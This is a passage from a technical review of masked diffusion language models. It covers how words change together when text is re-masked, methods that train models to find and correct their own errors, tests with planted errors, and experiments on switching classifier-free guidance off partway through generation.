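With few masks, the changes were mostly isolated words. As the share of masks grew, neighbouring words increasingly changed together. The correlation reached furthest, over 7 to 8 tokens, with about 60% of the text masked, and χ also peaked there. With still more masks, both fell again. (The appendix, which presents the sample passages, places the turning point nearer 50%.)

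The visible words may explain this rise and fall, because they limit what fits in the blanks. When 90% of the text is visible, the words around a blank usually leave few options, and a change in one blank has little effect on the next. When only 10% is visible, nearly everything changes in nearly every run, so knowing that one word changed does little to help predict whether another did. In between, the visible words may fit both the original meaning and a different one, and the first few words the sampler fills in can then determine which meaning the later words follow.

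These blocks extend beyond single gaps that the model filled with a new phrase. With 60% of tokens masked at random, a run of adjacent blanks is only 2.5 tokens long on average. A correlation that reaches over 7 or 8 tokens therefore extends past original words that stayed visible, and the text on both sides of those words changes together. Some of the correlation at the shortest distances probably arises because the model's tokens can be parts of words, and two halves of a word usually change together.

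Sclocchi and colleagues explain the peak by the hierarchical structure of language. They compare real language with an artificial one in which a hidden topic produces hidden subtopics, which produce smaller units and finally the visible symbols. They can calculate the ideal regeneration exactly for this artificial language, and the size of the blocks peaks at the noise level where the visible symbols stop being enough to recover the topic. In a model with no hierarchy, where nearby values are merely similar, the correlation keeps growing with the noise until nothing of the original is left.

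The peak in real text matches the hierarchical model and not this alternative, although other kinds of structure might also produce a peak. Sclocchi and colleagues make the stronger claim that it establishes a phase transition in language. For images, they could check that the peak fell where the subject of the picture changed, but for text they illustrate the change of meaning with sample passages. The peak of 7 to 8 tokens is also modest compared with the sharp transition the theory predicts for a very deep hierarchy.

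An average over distance can also miss connections between words that are far apart. In the Korean War passage with 70% masked, "North Americans" replaces "North Koreans" near the beginning and again near the end. The two changes probably influenced each other, but they are dozens of tokens apart, well beyond the range included in χ.

### Which words fix the others

In a forward-backward experiment, the sampler copies the visible words, so a word's survival is informative only if the word was masked. Some masked words will return because they are common. The word "the", for example, would often come back even if the whole passage were masked. The experimenter should therefore subtract from each word's return rate the rate at which it appears in the same position when the model starts from a fully masked passage.

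The remaining evidence shows that the visible words together support the original word. Sclocchi and colleagues' experiment had no prompt, so the support had to come from those words or from the network's general knowledge of language. That is an advantage over the keyword experiment, where the prompt named the missing word.

To find out which visible word is responsible, the experimenter can use the fact that the masks are random. For any two words A and B, A will be visible in some of the runs in which B is masked, and masked in others. Nothing else differs systematically between the two sets of runs, so the effect of showing A is

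P(B returns | B masked, A visible) − P(B returns | B masked, A masked).

This also gives a direction, which the correlation C can't because Cᵢⱼ and Cⱼᵢ are equal. The following example uses invented return rates for a holiday passage that mentions both Kyoto and Japan.

| Masked word | Returns when the other word is masked | Returns when the other word is visible | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 10% | 100% | 90 points |
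| Kyoto | 2% | 20% | 18 points |

Showing the network either "Kyoto" or "Japan" makes the other word ten times as likely, as Bayes' rule requires if the network's predictions are consistent. But only "Kyoto" fully determines the other word, because "Japan" still leaves a choice of cities.

The effect depends on how much of the text is masked. If only 10% of the passage is masked and it also mentions yen and a temple, the model will nearly always regenerate "Japan", whether or not "Kyoto" is visible. Heavier masking reduces this redundancy problem by hiding the other clues more often, but when almost everything is masked, the new text may no longer be about a holiday. It therefore helps to measure the effect at several masking levels, including the middle range where words change in blocks.

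Regenerating masked words does not reveal the order in which a model originally chose them. The sampler may have written "Japan" first, when other countries were still possible, and "Kyoto" later. In that run, "Japan" influenced the choice of "Kyoto", even though "Kyoto" would have been enough to determine "Japan". Sclocchi and colleagues used passages written by people, so those passages had no sampling order.

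Experiments on a model's drafts should start from text that the model itself produced. If the sampler fills blanks in random order, masking part of that text gives a plausible earlier draft. A sampler that starts with the blanks where the model's predictions are most confident produces different drafts, in which easy words appear early while difficult ones are still missing. To test those drafts, the experimenter has to save them during the original run and continue from the saved copies.

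## Models trained to find and correct their own errors

ReMDM masks good words as readily as bad ones, because its underlying model was never trained to identify which visible words are likely to be wrong. Several research groups have since trained models to identify them. An experimenter who plants an error in such a model's draft needs to know what kinds of wrong words the model was trained on, what makes its sampler change a visible word, and where the replacement comes from, because all three affect whether the error survives.

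### Scoring the visible words

PRISM, a method from *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (2025), adds a second output to an existing masked model. It scores each visible word by the same measure of quality as NAVIRA, the word's probability given the draft with that word masked. Masking the words one at a time to read off this probability would take a separate call for each, so PRISM learns to estimate it directly:

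1. Mask part of a real text.
2. Choose a blank and fill it with a word drawn from the model's own prediction.
3. Train the score to predict whether that word matches the original.

The draw in step 2 does not depend on the original word, so the best forecast in step 3 is the probability that the original was the drawn word, given the rest of the draft. The paper proves that this forecast is the only minimum of the training loss. If the network gives "26" a probability of one in a thousand when its position is blank, "26" should also score about one in a thousand when it is visible. The sampler masks words with low scores and fills the blanks in the usual way.

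RemeDi, which Huang and colleagues built from LLaDA, scores every position, whether it holds a word or a mask. At each step the sampler selects the highest-ranked positions, and the number it selects rises steadily over the run. It puts a new word in any selected position that is masked and re-masks any word whose position was not selected.

RemeDi's training has two stages. In the first, the program masks a share 1 − a of a real text and swaps a share 0.4a(1 − a) of the remaining words for random ones. When half the text is masked, one visible word in ten is wrong. The network learns to give intact words a score of 1 and swapped words 0. In the second stage, the model writes whole answers, and reinforcement learning favours the choices of words and masks that led to good answers, so the model also trains on its own mistakes.

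RemeDi masks about 9 words again per block of 32 tokens on the easiest problems in a mathematics test, and about 14 on the hardest. Not all of these words had low scores. Yao points out that the ranking is relative, so a correct word can be masked again because other positions scored even higher, and a planted error can remain because others scored lower.

*BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a scorer on errors that imitate words a model wrote too early. The training procedure masks much of a text, has the model guess the masked words, and inserts some of the most confident guesses into a copy of the text with fewer words masked. The scorer learns to spot the wrong guesses using words that were still masked when the model made them. During generation, BackPlay checks the draft every few steps and masks a small number of words whose error score exceeds a threshold. It temporarily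 exempts positions it has just masked, because otherwise the model could keep writing the same word and BackPlay could keep masking it.

BackPlay is convenient for causal tests because Liu and colleagues train only the scorer and freeze the rest of the network. An experimenter can switch the scorer off and still have the same generator. In a model with 1 billion parameters, training the two together lowered GSM8K accuracy from 61.3% to 60.6% when measured without correction. Comparing a jointly trained model with the original would mix the effect of correcting the draft with the effect of changing the generator.

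### Rewriting words in place

*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes ProSeCo, a method with no separate scorer. The training program masks a real text, and the network predicts the original. The network's top guesses form a complete text, mistakes included. The same network then reads this text and learns to predict the original word at every position, in addition to its normal training on filling in blanks.

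During generation, ProSeCo alternates between writing new words and correcting the draft. A correction works like this:

1. Put the network's top guess in every blank, so that the draft is complete.
2. Have the network predict every word of the complete draft, and replace the draft with its predictions. Repeat this a few times.
3. Copy the new words into the positions that were visible before the correction, and leave the others blank.
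4. Use the last predictions to choose which blanks to fill next.

Nothing has to mark a word as suspect. A visible word changes whenever the correction ends with a different word in its place.

This gives the guesses at blanks an influence they lack in a plain masked model. In the train example, the corrector would read the discarded guess "eight" as part of the sentence and could change "tonight" to "today" because of it. An experimenter could test this by swapping the guess for another word just before step 2 and comparing the visible words after step 3.

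Schiff and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA in several ways on the same data.

| Fine-tuning method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks only | 88.9% | 46.6% | 58.5% |
| Masks and random words | 89.0% | 48.5% | 64.0% |
| ProSeCo, corrections switched off | 91.4% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| ProSeCo, corrections switched on | 92.2% | 55.1% | 72.6% |

Much of the improvement appeared even with corrections switched off. On GSM8K, training accounts for 2.5 of the 3.3 points that ProSeCo gained over masks alone. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the extra training may make the network less sensitive to imperfect words in its context. Only the difference between the last two rows measures the effect of changing words during a run. On MBPP, another set of coding problems, that difference was 11.9 points, which is larger than in this table.

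They also ran the correction steps on the model fine-tuned with masks only. It failed to correct errors because it had not been trained to predict tokens at visible positions.

LLaDA2.1 also overwrites words, but only if the network's top prediction for a word's position is a different word with a probability above a threshold. The sampler checks the visible words of the response after each step that fills blanks. The official setting that Yao used has a threshold of 0.5. The errors that LLaDA2.1 is trained to correct are random words.

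This rule can leave a bad word in place even when the network gives it a fairly low probability. Yao wrote test sentences that show two ways this happens. In one about medicine, the visible word "eat" remained the top prediction at 0.41, while the better word "take" got only 0.25. In another, "water" was more probable than the visible "gasoline", at 0.27 to 0.16, but 0.27 was too low to trigger a change. So if an edited word survives in LLaDA2.1, that doesn't show it was the network's top prediction. Yao also saw LLaDA2.1-mini make the opposite error on a GSM8K problem, overwriting a correct token with a confident but wrong prediction.

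### Mixing masks with random words

A developer can also change the noise, instead of adding a corrector, so that the model learns from the start that visible words may be wrong. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) introduced GIDD, a family of models trained this way. According to *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026), each position in a training text keeps its original word with probability κ₁, gets a random word with probability κ₂, or becomes a mask with probability κ₃. These probabilities add up to 1 and change with the noise level.

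These models have no trigger for corrections either. At every step, the sampler works backwards through the noise at each position, allowing for the possibility that a visible word is a random one. GIDD's sampler may turn the word back into a mask before replacing it. SCDD, the model by Wang and colleagues that changed "COMM" to "email", skips that step and draws a new word directly.

Over a run of 1,024 steps, SCDD changed visible words 0.75 times per position on average, compared with 0.40 times for GIDD. These figures count all changes, including changes to good words and repeated changes at one position, so they are a poor measure of how many errors either model fixed.

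Another SCDD experiment is more useful for interpreting planted errors. Wang and colleagues trained the model with different noise schedules and recorded when it changed visible words during 512-step runs. When random words were most common in heavily masked training texts, the sampler made nearly 40% of its changes in the first 200 steps. When they were most common in lightly masked texts, it made most of its changes in the last 100 steps. The training schedule therefore partly determines when a planted word disappears, so a late repair doesn't prove that the model needed the later words to detect the error.

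Random noise also makes the basic task harder. On a web-text corpus, the masks-only model reached a perplexity of 24.7, while the two versions of SCDD reached 28.4 and 32.5. The models trained on mixed noise did worse on five of seven common-sense benchmarks.

### Random swaps and the model's own mistakes

LLaDA2.1, GIDD, SCDD and the first stage of RemeDi all learn from random words, while PRISM, BackPlay and ProSeCo learn from words that the model chose itself. Schiff and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Yao all doubt that random words are good training material, because a model's real mistakes usually fit the surrounding text fairly well.

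The formula for uniform noise in the section on edited words helps explain the problem. Suppose that a share e of the visible words in training are wrong. Let m be the probability that an inserted error is the particular word in question, and p the probability of that word given the rest of the draft. A scorer that has learned to tell inserted words from intact ones should give the word a score of about

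(1 − e)p / [(1 − e)p + em].

Take "26" in the pens example, with p at 0.001 and e at 0.1. If the errors in training are random words from a vocabulary of 50,000, m is 1/50,000 and the ideal score is 99.8%. The scorer would be right to trust the word, because a random swap would almost never produce a number that fits the sentence so well. Now suppose the errors are the model's own early guesses, and "26" makes up a fifth of them in this context. Then m is 0.2 and the ideal score falls to about 4%. The word and the draft are the same in both cases. (PRISM avoids this dependence on m because it trains its score only on the inserted word.)

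Liu and colleagues tested the effect by retraining BackPlay's scorer on random words and changing nothing else. They also tried masking words at random. These are the results on GSM8K when LLaDA filled four tokens per step:

| Method | Problems solved | Network calls per answer |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56.2% | 39.8 |
| Scorer trained on random words | 58.4% | 40.5 |
| Words masked at random | 63.1% | 58.7 |
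| Scorer trained on the model's own errors | 67.5% | 50.4 |

The last column roughly shows how much each method intervened, since the sampler has to fill every masked word again. The scorer trained on random words added less than one call per answer, which suggests that it seldom flagged a word. It did worse than masking words at random. All the methods used the same threshold, though, and a lower one might have helped this scorer. The experiment also isn't a full test of RemeDi, whose second stage trains the model on whole answers it writes itself.

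Training on random words as errors does help somewhat. Schiff and colleagues' table shows that adding them to the masks raised the HumanEval score by 5.5 points, although using ProSeCo's own errors raised it by 11 even before any correction. RemeDi's first stage beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.5 to 2.6 points on four benchmarks. Yao found that LLaDA2.1-mini solved 89.5% of GSM8K problems with its editing rule and 86.6% without it. So training on random words can help a model with its own mistakes, but a high success rate on random swaps is likely to overstate how well the model corrects its own mistakes.

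Training on a model's own words has a different weakness, because a word is labeled correct only if it exactly matches the original text. If the original text was "contain 24 pens" and the model predicted "make 24 pens", the scorer is trained to mark "make" as an error. A low score can therefore mean that other words would have fit just as well.

### Tests with known errors

Researchers measure correction directly by planting errors in a correct text and giving it to the model. At least three numbers matter: the share of planted errors the model changes, the share it repairs, and the share of correct words it damages.

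Wang and colleagues ran such a test on SCDD with 128 web texts. They replaced 5 to 50 tokens in each text with random ones, then ran one sampling step at the noise level of the last step in a 128-step run.

| Planted errors | Changed | Restored exactly | Perplexity before the step | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 69.4% | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| 10 | 100% | 65.2% | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 64.7% | 44.7 | 24.3 |
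| 50 | 100% | 64.4% | 154.8 | 25.5 |

The step changed almost every planted token and restored the original in about two-thirds of cases. Some of the other replacements may be acceptable synonyms, so the real repair rate could be higher. The surrounding words contained enough information to recover most of the originals, and this test had no prompt that could have supplied them.

But Wang and colleagues don't report how many correct words the step changed, so the 100% is hard to interpret. A program that rewrote every word would also score 100%. Replacing five random tokens with words that fit should lower the perplexity, yet in the first row it rose from 22.0 to 23.8, most likely because the step also changed some correct words for the worse.

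Changing even a small share of the correct tokens can matter, because they greatly outnumber the errors. In a 512-token text with five planted errors, a model that changed 1% of the correct tokens would alter about five.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* introduces a benchmark with more realistic errors. It starts with working programs from HumanEval, MBPP and extended versions of both. A script replaces chosen tokens with others of the same lexical category and the same length in tokens. For example, a plus sign might become a minus sign. The damaged program still looks like a program. Because the researchers know exactly where the errors are, they can measure separately whether a model finds them and whether it fixes them.

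The benchmark scores a repair by running the program, which solves the problem of synonyms because any fix that works counts. It only partly solves the problem of realism. The errors fit their surroundings better than random tokens do, but a script generated them, and the model may never make those particular mistakes. The original programs are also public and widely used, so a model may restore a token because it memorized the program rather than infer it from the other tokens.

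An experimenter could avoid both problems by collecting errors from the model's own runs. For example, they could have the model write programs, keep the failures that changing a single token would fix, and present each one at the step where the wrong token first appeared. They could then insert random errors and same-category errors at the same positions for comparison. If the model repairs most of the random errors but few of its own, a test with random swaps alone would have overstated its ability to correct its own errors.

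### Masking a suspect word or overwriting it

A model that finds a suspect word can overwrite it immediately, or mask it and fill the blank later. Yao argues for masking. A wrong replacement can mislead the model's predictions for other positions, as "Japan" did in the tower sentence, while a mask adds no false word. Masking also lets the model remove a word before it has a confident replacement, which LLaDA2.1's editing rule doesn't allow.

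To compare the two ways of handling suspect words fairly, Yao used the same method to find the words in both cases. The method that worked best across tasks flags a word when the network's probability for it falls below 0.7. CORE, an earlier method, flags words whose predictions are sensitive to changes in the surrounding context. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems that LLaDA2.1-mini solved.

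| How the sampler finds suspect words | Overwrite | Mask and fill later |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.1's editing rule | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Probability below 0.7 | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| CORE, checking every 8 steps | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| CORE, checking every 2 steps | 85.2% | 89.4% |

Masking did better in every row, but the advantage was only 0.2 points with LLaDA2.1's own rule. That rule flags a word only if the network already has a confident replacement, so masking helps less. Masking also takes more computation. With the 0.7 rule, it needed 0.58 network calls per token, compared with 0.26 for overwriting. Even random masking caught up when given enough calls, reaching 91.3% at 2.88 calls per token.

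Yao found a far larger difference in RemeDi, which solved 86.3% of the problems with its normal masking and 67.0% when the sampler overwrote words instead. This comparison is much less fair because Huang and colleagues trained RemeDi to predict words only at masked positions, so its predictions at visible positions were not meant as replacements.

Masking a suspect word has two possible benefits. It hides the word from the network, which may be biased towards keeping a word it can still read. It also postpones the choice of a replacement, so that other parts of the draft can change first. In a further control, Yao tested the first benefit alone by masking each suspect word and filling the blank immediately.

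| What the sampler does with a suspect word | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Overwrites it | 89.4% |
| Masks it and fills the blank at once | 90.0% |
| Masks it and fills the blank later | 91.1% |

The order suggests that hiding the word and waiting both help, but neither increase is statistically significant. In another test, when Yao allowed the sampler to mask each position only once instead of up to three times, most of the gain over editing disappeared. Some words may therefore have come back before the text around them had settled.

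Masking with the 0.7 rule beat LLaDA2.1's editing on 15 of 17 benchmarks, by 0.06 to 3.66 points. It made no clear difference in two models not trained to correct errors, raising the GSM8K score of LLaDA's base version by 0.08 points and lowering Dream's by 0.30.

Yao also reports how many answers got worse, which average scores don't show. On GSM8K, masking corrected 56 answers that editing had got wrong and spoiled 35 that editing had got right. Editing had answered 89.6% of the 1,319 problems correctly, so masking fixed about 41% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 3% of the right ones. Because there were so many more right answers, spoiling even 3% of them cancelled more than half of the benefit.

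The model restored most of the words that the sampler had masked. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, it wrote a different token in only 1.2% of those positions. Low confidence in a word is therefore a poor sign that the model will change it. The result also means that a few changed words can change an answer.

### Repaired words and the influence of the draft

When a model repairs a planted error, the prompt and the rest of the draft together have outweighed the wrong word. The repair doesn't show that the draft has no influence, because the words that outweighed the error may be part of the draft.

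Huang and colleagues show a run in which RemeDi wrote "making" as a verb and later wrote "tests and estimators" as its object. The model then masked "making" and replaced it with "developing". If the new object led to the replacement, the final text contains "developing" because of words in an unfinished draft. One run isn't enough to establish this, but an experimenter could test it by masking "tests and estimators" in the saved draft and checking whether the confidence score for "making" goes up.

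In the pens example, the number that replaces "26" can show whether the model relied on the prompt or on the rest of the draft. Suppose the prompt still says "4 boxes of 6 pens", but the experimenter changes the draft to "4 boxes of 7 pens make 26 pens" and clamps the "7". If the model replaces "26" with "24", it has followed the prompt, and if it writes "28", it has followed the draft. Both replacements remove the planted error, so counting repaired errors would not distinguish them.

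An error can also influence the text before the model repairs it. BackPlay checks for errors only every few steps, and Yao's method never masks a word in the same step that wrote it. Until "26" is corrected, it is part of the context for every new word. The model might write "21 pens are left" and only then change "26" to "24". The finished solution would contain the correct product but a wrong answer caused by the planted word, which no longer appears in the text.

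Experimenters can measure this by clamping the error for a set number of steps, letting the sampler correct it, and repeating the test with longer clamps. They would record how often "24" returns and how often the answer is 21. If the share of 21s rose with the length of the clamp, even though the model restored "24" in nearly every run at every length, the temporary error would have influenced the answer. The neutral edit needs clamps of the same lengths.

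## Guiding the early steps and then switching the guidance off

Guidance shifts the model's predictions for every open position, at every step, toward a chosen property such as a topic, a length or a positive tone, whereas editing a word changes only one position at one step. Researchers mostly use guidance to control the finished text, but they can also test whether the draft drives that text by switching guidance off partway and letting the model finish without it.

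### Classifier guidance in Diffusion-LM

In 2022, Li and colleagues steered Diffusion-LM with a classifier, a second network that estimates how likely a text is to have the desired property. They trained the classifier on noisy word vectors so that it could judge unfinished drafts. Because these drafts consist of numbers, a program can calculate which small change to each number would raise the classifier's estimate. At every denoising step, it moves the new draft x in the direction that increases

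λ log p(x | previous draft) + log p(property | x).

The first term, weighted by λ, is the fluency term, which measures how probable the new draft is under the diffusion model given the previous one. The second term comes from the classifier. Li and colleagues found that they needed the fluency term to get fluent text. They made three such updates per step and cut the number of steps from 2,000 to 200 to save time.

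They tested the method on short restaurant reviews, with 200 targets per task and 50 samples per target. A target could be a fact to mention, such as Japanese food, or a grammatical structure to follow. They compared it with two ways of steering an autoregressive model. PPLM adjusts the model's activations with a classifier's gradient, and FUDGE reweights each possible next word by an estimate of whether the complete text will meet the target. They also compared it with copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned separately for each task.

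| Task | PPLM | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a given fact | 9.9 | 69.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| Match a sequence of parts of speech | – | 27.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Match a whole syntax tree | – | 17.9 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| Put a given type of phrase at a given place | – | 54.2 | 93.8 | 54.4 |

(The scores are percentages, except that the syntax-tree row gives an F1 score out of 100.)

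Diffusion-LM did best when the target concerned the structure of the whole sentence. FUDGE generates text from left to right, and after one wrong word its classifier gives every continuation a low score.

These scores show that the control works, but not that the early drafts mattered. The classifier acts until the last step, and in a continuous model it can still move every word vector then. Even if each draft had almost no influence on later ones, the classifier could reach 81% by pushing the vectors into place near the end.

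### Classifier-free guidance in masked models

A program can't nudge a masked draft in this way, because it consists of whole words and blanks. Classifier-free guidance changes the network's predictions instead. The network reads the draft twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it. Each reading gives a logit for every candidate word, which is a log probability up to a constant. The sampler then uses

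guided logit = conditional logit + w × (conditional logit − unconditional logit).

At w = 0 the model runs as usual. A larger w favours words that the prompt makes more likely. For example, if "sunny" has a probability of 0.2 with the prompt and 0.05 without it, while "the" has 0.4 in both cases, then with w = 2 the formula multiplies the weight of "sunny" by (0.2/0.05)², or 16, and leaves that of "the" unchanged. "Sunny" goes from half as likely as "the" to eight times as likely.

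A plain masked model carries only its draft from one step to the next, meaning the words written so far and the positions still blank. If the experimenter stops guidance at some step, everything the guidance contributed must therefore be in the draft at that step.

The network still reads the prompt after the switch, however, so the comparison that matters is with runs that never had guidance. Let S(t) be the success rate when guidance stops at fraction t of the run. Then

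- S(t) − S(0) is what guidance up to t added by changing the draft, and
- S(1) − S(t) is what further guidance would still add.

If S(t) is well above S(0), the guided drafts raised the chance of success, because the same network finished all the texts with the same prompt and the same rule. A property that persists after the guidance is switched off is therefore much stronger evidence about the draft than one that appears under constant guidance.

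### The release experiment

Zhou and colleagues ran this test on the chat version of LLaDA, using 13 subtasks with 200 prompts each. For example, prompts asked for text that contained three to ten given keywords, avoided commas, had a positive tone, or was 40% to 80% as long as a source text. A program checked each result, using a fixed classifier for tone. The sampler filled one of 64 positions at each of 64 steps, so the fraction of steps completed equals the visible fraction a.

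They first tried nine guidance strengths, from w = 0 to w = 4, with 24 runs per prompt at each. For 62% of the prompts, at least one strength raised the success rate by more than 10 points. Another 23% already succeeded at least 80% of the time without guidance and changed little with it. Guidance harmed 9%, where the strongest setting lowered success by more than 10 points and no setting raised it by that much. For the other 4%, hardly any runs succeeded at any strength. Dream's shares were nearly the same. The shares varied widely between subtasks. Of the ten-keyword prompts, 93% needed guidance, while on prompts that set how often a word should appear, guidance harmed 29% and helped about as many.

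For the release test, they fixed w at 2 and recorded one guided run per prompt. They saved the draft at seven points between 5% and 60% of the way through the run, then finished each saved draft 24 times with guidance and 24 times without.

They define the commitment horizon a* as the smallest t for which

S(s) ≥ S(1) − ε for every s from t to 1,

where ε is the loss that the experimenter will accept. The condition has to hold at every later point too, because success can recover for a while and then drop again. In practice, they took the earliest saved draft from which unguided continuations succeeded at least 90% of the time and guided ones did at most 10 points better, and required the same of every later saved draft. To count as a handoff from guidance to the ordinary model, a prompt also had to have benefited from guidance at an earlier point.

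Adding up their counts over all 2,600 prompts gives this picture:

| What happened when guidance stopped | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance helped early, and the model could then finish alone | 905 | 35% |
| The model succeeded without guidance from the start | 696 | 27% |
| Neither kind of continuation reached the success threshold | 774 | 30% |
| Guidance still helped at the last tested point | 132 | 5% |
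| Guidance did harm | 77 | 3% |
| Other | 16 | 1% |

About a third of the prompts therefore have no horizon before the end of the run. On most of these, the model failed too often with or without guidance, and only 132 clearly still depended on guidance. Because the threshold is as high as 90%, the failures can include prompts on which the model succeeds fairly often.

The next table compares guidance throughout with guidance up to each prompt's own horizon. Zhou and colleagues picked the horizon using one half of the continuations and measured success on the other half, so that a switch point that did well by chance would not inflate the measured success.

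| Subtask | Guided throughout | Guided to the horizon | Median horizon | No horizon before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three keywords | 82.8% | 81.9% | 0.22 | 27% |
| Five keywords | 64.4% | 63.6% | 0.26 | 49% |
| Ten keywords | 76.2% | 75.0% | 0.39 | 42% |
| Length | 82.1% | 83.7% | 0.16 | 27% |
| Positive tone | 66.6% | 70.8% | 0.30 | 46% |
| Frequency of capitalised words | 73.7% | 73.9% | 0.42 | 35% |

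The median horizon ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 across the 12 subtasks that had any horizons. All 13 subtasks met the standard Zhou and colleagues had set in advance, which was a loss of no more than 3 points after allowing for sampling error. Stopping the guidance early helped on positive tone.

The 3-point standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because a prompt without a horizon keeps its guidance to the end and so counts as zero loss. When Zhou and colleagues left those prompts out, five of the 12 remaining subtasks missed the standard, although the average loss never exceeded 3.3 points.

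These figures also don't separate the effect of the draft from what the model could do unaided. Another experiment in the same paper separates them better. In it, guidance stopped at fixed points for all 2,600 prompts, including those without a horizon, and the model then filled four positions per step without guidance.

| Subtask | Never guided | Guided for the first 20% | Guided for the first 50% | Guided throughout |
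|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 45% | 71% | 77% | 81% |
| Ten keywords | 31% | 47% | 63% | 74% |
| Several requirements at once | 49% | 64% | 78% | 87% |
| Positive tone | 57% | 61% | 63% | 64% |
| All 13 subtasks | 54% | 62% | 68% | 72% |

For length, guiding the draft until a fifth of its words were in place and then switching guidance off raised success from 45% to 71%, nearly three-quarters of the full benefit of guidance. For ten keywords, guiding the first fifth of the run gave little more than a third of the full benefit. The sampler filled positions one at a time while guidance was on, which might have helped by itself, but unguided runs that filled positions one at a time throughout averaged 53% over the 13 subtasks, about the same as the 54% in the table.

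So early drafts do affect whether the finished text has the property, but this may be simple copying. If a required keyword is already visible when the guidance is switched off, the copying rule will keep it there. Length could be fixed in a similar way if the sampler has already written the token that marks the end of the answer, as it did too early in Makarov and colleagues' test. Zhou and colleagues don't report which visible tokens accounted for the length results. Masking any end marker at the switch and checking whether the length still came out right would show how much of the effect was copying.

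Positive tone is harder to explain by a single copied token, but guidance also added the least there, 7 points in the table above.

### How much of the text is still open at the horizon

In separate runs with 48-token texts, Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the text was still unwritten when guidance could stop. At the median horizon, 70% of positions were still masked in the keyword runs, 78% in the length runs and 55% in the positive-tone runs. They describe this as commitment before realization, meaning that the outcome is nearly settled while most of the words are missing.

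The horizon applies only to the property that the program checks. The switch point kept affecting which words ended up in the text until somewhere between 50% and 85% of the run, long after the success rate had levelled off. A run can be almost certain to produce a text of the right length while the content is still undecided. To find out when the subject, the argument or the answer settled, an experimenter has to define success in terms of that property and measure a new horizon for it.

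A high success rate also doesn't guarantee good text. When guided runs filled 16 positions per step instead of one, the share of texts that avoided commas rose from 80% to 99%, but perplexity got worse. Garbled text can easily be free of commas. Guidance itself also worsened perplexity. Switching it off at each prompt's horizon lowered perplexity in 11 of 12 subtasks, and on length it fell from 228 to 122.

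The type of requirement explains only about 10% of the variation in horizons, and the rest is between prompts of the same type. Using each prompt's own horizon as the switch point beat the best single switch point by 9.5 points on keywords, 11.9 on length and 13.4 on positive tone. The order of the types also changed between runs. Tone had the latest median horizon in the 48-token runs, but keywords had a later one than tone in the 64-token runs. Lengthening the text from 32 to 128 tokens raised the median horizon for ten keywords from 0.22 to 0.45 but left the median for length requirements at 0.15.

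A horizon may be partly specific to a single run. Zhou and colleagues started new runs of the 905 handoff prompts and stopped guidance at the point recorded in the old run. The success rate was 82%, compared with 93% when guidance continued throughout. Over all 2,600 prompts, most of which never switched, the loss was about 4 points. They attribute most of the gap to selection, since a prompt was more likely to enter the group if its recorded run had gone well. They also say that runs of the same prompt may really differ, as one would expect if the drafts matter.

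The new runs also show that success rises gradually as guidance stays on longer. With four positions per step after the switch, the success rate was 63% when guidance stopped a tenth of the run before the recorded horizon, 81% at the horizon, and 87% a tenth after it. Success seems to rise fastest around the horizon rather than level off there.

Watching a run is a poor way to find this point. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the network's confidence, the entropy of its predictions and the order in which positions filled up. It placed the horizon in the correct third of the range in 44.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It did no better than guessing on a type of requirement it hadn't trained on. A draft's confidence is a weak indicator of whether guidance can stop, so finding out requires switching the guidance off.

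### Why a guided step helps

A draft's committor is its chance of success if the ordinary model finishes it. Without guidance, the committor stays the same on average from one step to the next, which makes it a martingale.

Guidance can raise that average. It multiplies the probability of each possible next draft by e^(wδ), where δ is the difference between the conditional and unconditional logits, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a small w, the average gain in the committor is approximately

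w × Cov(δ, q),

where q is the committor of the next draft. The covariance is positive if the drafts that guidance favours tend to be the ones with better chances.

Suppose the sampler is about to write one of two equally likely words. Unguided continuations succeed 90% of the time after the first word and 30% after the second, so the current committor is 0.6. If δ is 1 for the first word and 0 for the second, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. With w = 0.2, the formula predicts a gain of 3 percentage points, which is almost exactly right. With w = 2, it predicts 30 points, but the true gain is 23, so the formula is only a rough guide at the strength Zhou and colleagues used.

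According to the formula, guidance can fail in three ways. If the prompted and unprompted networks differ by the same amount on every possible next draft, guidance changes nothing. If all of those drafts have the same chance of success, guidance changes the words but not the chance of success. If guidance favours drafts with worse chances, it makes success less likely. Guidance also only reweights drafts that the ordinary model could already reach, so it can't produce any others.

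The loss from switching guidance off now equals the sum of the expected gains from all the remaining guided steps. The horizon is therefore the point from which those gains are too small to matter. These equations don't determine when that point comes, because they hold whether the sampler settles the outcome early, late or evenly over the run.

The explanation is also incomplete in practice. Zhou and colleagues looked for individual steps with positive covariance in prompts that depended on guidance. They found none in 97% of the length prompts, 82% of the tone prompts and 52% of the keyword prompts. When they applied guidance only at the steps they had detected in keyword prompts, they recovered about 18% of the benefit of guidance. This was a small exploratory test with 16 runs per condition, but it suggests that the benefit builds up more diffusely. They leave the question open, and the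 release results don't depend on the answer.

### Do topic and tone settle at different times?

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) studied timing using the models' internal activations. They trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, for four models: LLaDA, Dream, Sahoo and colleagues' masked model (MDLM), and SEDD, which is the same size as MDLM but has a different training loss. They picked out features that distinguish sports from business texts, positive from negative reviews, and formal from informal writing, then recorded how the activity of these features grew during generation.

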